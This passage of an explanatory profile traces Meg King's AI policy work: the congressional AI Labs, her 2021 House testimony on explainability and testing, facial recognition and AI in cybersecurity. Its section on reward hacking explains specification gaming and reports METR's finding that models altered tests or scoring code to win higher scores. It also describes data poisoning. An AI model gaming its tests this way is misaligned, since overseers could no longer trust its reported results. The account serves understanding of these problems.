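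None of this evidence comes from an independent evaluation. The 2016 review for the Hewlett Foundation came before the AI Lab and concerned cybersecurity grants. Because the center turned applicants away, it could easily have run a fair test by choosing among equally qualified aides by lottery. Some months later, it could have asked both those admitted and those turned away to find the weak points in a vendor's testimony or write questions for a hearing. It is reasonable to believe that aides liked the course and learned something from it, but without such a comparison, the claim that Congress made better decisions as a result remains unproven.

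### After King

Kellee Wicker later led the Science and Technology Innovation Program, and the Labs became more specialized. The Wilson Center advertised an Advanced AI Lab for congressional staff in summer 2024, another for the executive branch that fall, and another series from March 21 to May 2, 2025. Topics included the most capable AI models, AI safety and security, open-source models and deepfakes. The center limited the two pilot versions to alumni of the basic course and said on its application form that it would probably not accept several people from the same office. The advanced course partly addressed the complaint that six weeks is too short, at least for aides who stayed in government long enough to return.

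On March 14, 2025, a week before that spring series was due to open, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Wilson Center and several other bodies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. The center was exposed to such an order because about a third of its operating money came from a federal appropriation, according to the encyclopedia article *Wilson Center*. After the order, the center's website still invited applications for a summer congressional series, with the application period opening on March 31, and listed an executive branch series for July to September. These plans do not establish that either summer course took place.

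The Labs moved to the Meridian International Center, a nonpartisan diplomacy organization in Washington, which held a reception to welcome them on October 14, 2025. Meridian's *Tech Labs Reception* lists guests from the FBI, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, among others. Ten days later, Meridian announced a new technology center under Wicker, who had come from the Wilson Center. So the Labs kept the same name, six-week format and leader after the move.

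Meridian has also widened the audience. Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* lists basic and advanced AI courses, a cybersecurity course, and a two-day pilot on AI and AI safety for diplomats, including embassy staff. The courses are still free, and the six-week ones still require participants to attend five of the six sessions. Meridian claims 1,500 alumni, 300 more than the Wilson Center's count of participants. Both figures are round, and the two organizations may have counted different things, so the difference is a poor guide to how many people the Labs have taught since the move.

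The change of host makes the old question about industry influence more pressing. Meridian International Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 99 members in its corporate council, and Teresa Carlson, a Meridian trustee who runs the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst, helped to launch the Labs there. These ties give an aide good reason to ask who pays for a free course and who picks the speakers, though they don't mean that companies choose the lessons. The report's account of the Labs covers the reception and the curriculum but doesn't give the number of classes or graduates for 2025. Meridian then advertised an Advanced AI Lab for six Fridays between September 25 and November 6, 2026, open to federal staff who had taken the basic course or could show equivalent training.

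## What has King argued about AI's risks and how to govern them?

King made her fullest public argument about AI on October 13, 2021, in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. In her written statement, *Beyond I, Robot* (King, 2021), she dismissed the idea of robot overlords and focused on ordinary systems that fail in ways their makers did not foresee.

### Weak incentives and vague principles

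King argued that companies have little reason to build ethics into a product during development, because a company that slows down to look for possible harms may lose the market to a competitor that doesn't. Companies and international bodies had published ethical frameworks, largely because they worried about consumers' trust, but most were too vague to apply. She told the committee to watch two of them, one from the European Commission and one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

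People at the hearing disagreed about the incentives. Anthony Gonzalez, the task force's senior Republican, says in the transcript that businesses already recognize an incentive to make their algorithms transparent and fair (House Committee on Financial Services, *Beyond I, Robot*, 2022). Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade group for software companies, said its members depend on their customers' trust, and he brought a framework with more than 50 checks for bias. That dependence does give vendors a reason to avoid bias, since a bank can switch vendors if the software looks unfair, but a borrower whom the software turns down can't put the same pressure on the vendor.

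King's complaint about vagueness was better supported. Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, speaking in a personal capacity, had examined 19 policy documents on AI governance, and most were discussion papers or high-level principles.

The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, advised companies to take their time over new AI tools. King, explaining why companies tend to ignore such advice, said that slowing down could cost them money. King also warned that a company that finds an ethical problem too late may lose much more.

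King described a plan that European regulators had announced that spring. It would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, such as social credit scoring, and require transparency for others, such as chatbots. It would also impose fines, which are directly relevant to the problem King identified because they make it more expensive to skip the work. The plan became law in 2024 as the EU's AI Act.

### What overseers should examine

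King wanted any framework for the financial sector to cover explainability, data inputs, testing and the system's whole life.

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a given result. King used the word more broadly and wanted overseers to ask why a company built a system, what outcomes it intended, how the system can fail, and how people can report and correct errors. These are good questions for an aide with no technical training, because a company can answer them without getting into the model's inner workings. But the answers would not explain an individual decision, such as why a bank denied someone a loan.

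King mentioned LIME, a technique from the University of Washington for explaining a single decision by an AI model. It makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only for cases close to the original one. For a refused loan, it might show that two late payments counted heavily and income hardly at all. LIME works on almost any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. But the formula is an approximation, and it doesn't show whether the bank should have given late payments so much weight.

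Representative Sean Casten doubted that anyone could audit the most complex systems. He had once run a utility and built a program that predicted its revenue very well, but he had no idea how it worked. King answered with the AI Lab's package-delivery exercise, in which changing the weight of each variable shows what drives the prediction. She conceded that nobody may be able to explain a whole system, and suggested requiring a level of confidence along with a check that works across different models. Casten replied that her approach suited a model with a limited number of known inputs, not a neural network with a practically infinite number. The transcript records no reply from King. His objection is harder to answer now that many systems accept any text a user types.

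The transcript also seems to mix up two speakers. It attributes an answer recommending compliance testing to King, but Gonzalez, who spoke next, credited it to Miriam Vogel of EqualAI. Another answer, attributed to Vogel, cites a Wilson Center researcher and is probably King's. That speaker was undecided on whether AI should meet a higher standard than people do, because AI systems beat people at narrow tasks but handle context badly.

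### One job loss, several databases

King explained the danger of bad data with a hypothetical case. Someone loses a job in the pandemic and is refused unemployment benefits because of incorrect data. The rent is late, and the landlord sues. The lawsuit fails because of a federal moratorium, but it stays on the public record, and other landlords can use it to turn the person down. Because of data about these troubles, the person sees ads for lower-paying jobs. The late rent also makes it harder to finance a car, which the person needs to get to one of those jobs.

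Only the first record in this chain is wrong. The landlord did sue and the rent was late, so a regulator who checked the car lender's data for accuracy would find no mistake. Correcting the benefits record would not remove the lawsuit. King said the cycle could continue without intervention or a redress process, but she didn't say who would run that process or whether it could make the lender reconsider. She also suggested synthetic data, which is artificial data that developers generate to make up for inaccurate or biased historical records. That could help if a model has learned from skewed examples, but it would not help a person with a false record.

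### What King asked Congress to do

There were no enforceable standards for testing AI systems in 2021, and King called companies' testing "uneven at best." She wanted the committee to guide and support this testing, and said developers would need time and resources to involve the people their systems were most likely to affect. She also asked members to look at machine learning operations, the work of deploying, monitoring and updating models, because problems there might give early warning of a failure that could spread through the financial system. And she wanted them to ask how companies' systems took account of the pandemic, when presumably many reliable borrowers missed payments.

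Representative Barry Loudermilk favored keeping records of everything that goes into an algorithm. King thought records were useful but said the code behind some systems changes so often that they soon become complicated. She preferred Broussard's proposal for a regulatory sandbox, a protected setting where a company tests its algorithm for bias, fixes what it finds and tests again. In Broussard's version, regulators would have a limited view of the process that excludes trade secrets.

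King did not name an agency to oversee any of this, set a pass mark for the tests or say what should happen to a company that failed them. She described Europe's penalties without recommending them for the United States. The lack of enforcement is the weakest part of her case, because if slowing down puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, guidance from a congressional committee is unlikely to change their behavior much. Witnesses had only five minutes to speak, but her written statement leaves out these details too.

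### Reward hacking

Some systems do exactly what their builders told them to, with bad results. King's examples were a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more, and a boat in a video game that loops in place to collect points instead of winning the race. The boat example comes from a 2016 article by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the goal it was given without doing what its designers wanted.

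Some invented scores show how this happens. Suppose a boat that finishes a two-minute race earns 200 points for hitting targets and a 100-point bonus for finishing, or 300 in all. Another boat circles a lagoon where three 10-point targets reappear every ten seconds. It earns 30 points each time, or 360 in two minutes. A system trained to maximize points will therefore learn to circle. The designers could raise the bonus to 200, which would make finishing worth 400. But on a longer course with the same targets, circling would win again because the boat would have more time to collect points.

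| Invented scores | Two-minute course | Three-minute course |
|---|---|---|
| Finish, with a 100-point bonus | 300 | 300 |
| Finish, with a 200-point bonus | 400 | 400 |
| Circle the lagoon | 360 | 540 |

King quoted a paper on this problem, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, one of whom she described as a Wilson Center machine learning expert. They argued that designers choose a scoring rule with certain situations in mind, and that the rule may go wrong in others. Their proposal was to build systems that treat the rule as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the last word. For each goal the designer might really have, the system works out how likely the designer would have been to write this rule for the training situations:

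P(goal | rule, training) ∝ P(rule | goal, training) × P(goal)

The last term is how plausible the goal was to begin with. In an unfamiliar situation, the system then picks an action with an acceptable outcome under every goal that remains plausible. In the paper's example, a robot's designers consider grass and dirt paths but not lava. A robot that follows their rule literally may drive straight through lava. With the new method, it goes around, because the rule is poor evidence of what the designers would want around lava.

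The method assumes that the rule produces good behavior in training. The boat in Amodei and Clark's game went wrong in the game it trained on, so its designers had to notice that it was circling and change the score.

Reward hacking has since spread well beyond games. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had altered tests or scoring code to get higher scores on programming tasks.

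### A bad goal is different from an attack

Six days after the hearing, King published a blog post, the Wilson Center's *Cybersecurity and AI*. The center's *STIP & AI*, a list of the program's past work, credits the post to her alone. In it, she classes the boat and the vacuum cleaner as "hacking AI", along with data poisoning, which means tampering with the data an AI system learns from to change its behavior. She warns that "these same techniques" could do far more serious harm.

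But the boat's designers chose a poor score and the system maximized it, without anyone using a technique on it. Data poisoning requires an adversary, and it can ruin a system that has a sensible goal. If a lender's software chooses borrowers to maximize the number who make their first-year payments, it may come to favor loans with low early payments that balloon later, even if nobody has tampered with the data. If an intruder alters the repayment records, the lender has a security problem. Better passwords and closer control of the data would help against the intruder but wouldn't fix the badly chosen goal.

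King probably groups the two because the post describes cyber operations broadly, as making computers act in ways that nobody intended. They also overlap somewhat, since an attacker can find and exploit a badly written goal. Still, an aide who treated both as hacking might ask a vendor only about intruders when the vendor's own instructions were to blame.

### Who gains from AI in cybersecurity

King wrote about AI and cyberattacks in 2018 with Jacob Rosen, a colleague at the Wilson Center. The World Economic Forum republished their article, *AI raises the risk of cyberattack*, the next year. They argued that most attacks took time, money and skilled people, which deterred some criminals and gave defenders a chance to notice the rest. Automation would reduce the need for all three, but it would also help defenders spot unusual activity and find flaws in their own software. In one test, an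 automated system called Mayhem found ten exploitable flaws in 60 hours in a program that other researchers had already checked.

They concluded that whichever side deployed the technology faster would have the advantage. The original version, the Wilson Center's *The Real Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, ends with a call for policymakers to encourage analysis of best practices and consider setting standards for these tools. By 2021 King was more cautious, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. She reasoned that each side learns from the other, so hackers would test their software against AI-based defenses and improve it.

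The two positions are compatible, because the 2018 article did not predict which side would be faster. Evidence from 2025 supports its view that both sides would automate. That August, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 of the organizers' planted flaws and patched 43. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few.

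AI has become much better at this work since then, but speed alone may not decide whether attackers or defenders benefit more. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get everybody to install it. AI helps least with that last step. King was right not to say in 2021 which side would benefit more, and it is still hard to tell.

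### How narrow is AI?

At the end of her testimony, King stressed that AI systems were still narrow. In many applications they were far better than people at specific tasks, but they failed at tasks that required strategy or an understanding of context. She and Aaron Shull of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had made a similar point in *How Can Policy Makers Predict the Unpredictable?*, an introduction to a set of essays on AI and security. They saw little evidence that narrow systems would rapidly develop general intelligence, and cited a critical review of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

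This view has not held up well. GPT-3's successors became general-purpose assistants within a few years. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove new mathematical theorems and help a congressional aide draft an amendment, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. King and Shull did acknowledge that governments would have to revise their approach if AI became general.

The change also makes King's framework harder to apply. She told Loudermilk that a financial services committee had the advantage of specific uses to examine. A regulator can test a loan model on loans, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a bank uses it to assess borrowers. But King's warning that AI breaks "in places we are not looking" matters more for a system that people use for many different tasks.

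### Facial recognition

In November 2021 King and three Wilson Center colleagues published *Broadening the Conversation around Facial Recognition* (Bowser et al., 2021), a study of the technology in consumer products. They interviewed 16 experts at nine institutions, most of them private companies. They looked at products that take reasonable steps to tell people about the technology and let them opt out, which excluded most police uses.

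The interviews illustrate the choices that developers face. A system that controls entry to a building can wrongly admit a stranger or wrongly refuse an employee. One interviewee called the first error "a disaster" and the second an "inconvenience." Fairness can also conflict with privacy. Developers need photographs of many kinds of faces to reduce bias, but IBM faced a class action after it used photographs from Flickr in a dataset meant to be diverse. Two of the companies said the lawsuit had influenced their decision to put privacy ahead of collecting more data.

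The policy ideas come mostly from the interviewees. They wanted national guidance, a larger role for the federal standards agency NIST, and clear rules on how companies may collect facial data. They also thought bans could be harmful and unrealistic, as one would expect from companies that sell the technology. Several complained that too few people in government understand technology. That complaint serves the Wilson Center's interests, since it ran courses for people in government.

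Bowser and colleagues went further in the study than King had in her testimony a month earlier on one point. They wrote that standards need incentives, such as requirements from Congress, conditions in government contracts, or preferred-vendor lists for companies that do well in tests. King's statement to the task force would have been stronger with such a proposal. But the idea may not have been hers, since she was one of four authors and the study doesn't show which of them contributed it.

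### Did King propose a national strategy?

Anne Bowser, not King, wrote the Wilson Center's call for a grand strategy on AI. The title page of the paper, *Beyond Bans* (Bowser, 2020), lists her as the only author. King directed the program that published the paper and may well have agreed with it.

King's summary of the December 2020 panel on Congress's AI agenda also needs careful reading. The Wilson Center text includes an unattributed statement that the United States had historically lacked a defense strategy that included an overarching AI strategy. Most of the other proposals came from the congressional aides on the panel. Dahlia Sokolov of the House science committee staff wanted work on preventing harm before a system is in use, because laws against misuse apply only afterward. Sam Mulopulos, Senator Rob Portman's adviser, called for best practices and voluntary standards, and said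 industry's main request was for good government data. Sean Duggan, an aide to Senator Martin Heinrich, thought AI's future could be limited if nobody could explain it to a person on the street. King's testimony ten months later also dealt with testing and explainability, so she may have drawn on the discussion, or simply have invited people who shared her interests.

King came closest to a strategy in about 2019, when she and Rosen proposed in *Building a North American Technology Trust* that the United States, Canada and Mexico work together on AI and five other fields, including quantum computing and biotechnology. Their main reason was competition with China, which has a huge population producing data and a government that can move quickly. The three countries would set up test centers at universities, pool anonymized data, agree on a legal framework for sharing ideas and hold an annual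 summit. The article is mostly about staying ahead, with much less on preventing harm, and it includes no budget. King and Rosen admitted that companies have no financial interest in sharing their data, which was a serious problem for a plan that relied on pooling it.

King and Shull offered advice that any government could use. They wanted policymakers to build a network of experts they could call on, keep their strategies flexible, work out which uses of AI most need rules, and fit national rules to international ones that protect human rights. They also thought governments could build on existing regulators, such as those for car safety. Their advice is sensible, but it sets no national priorities and assigns no responsibilities. King does not appear to have published a national AI strategy of her own.

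NVIDIA's author page lists one article by King for the company's blog, which she wrote as an NVIDIA policy director.
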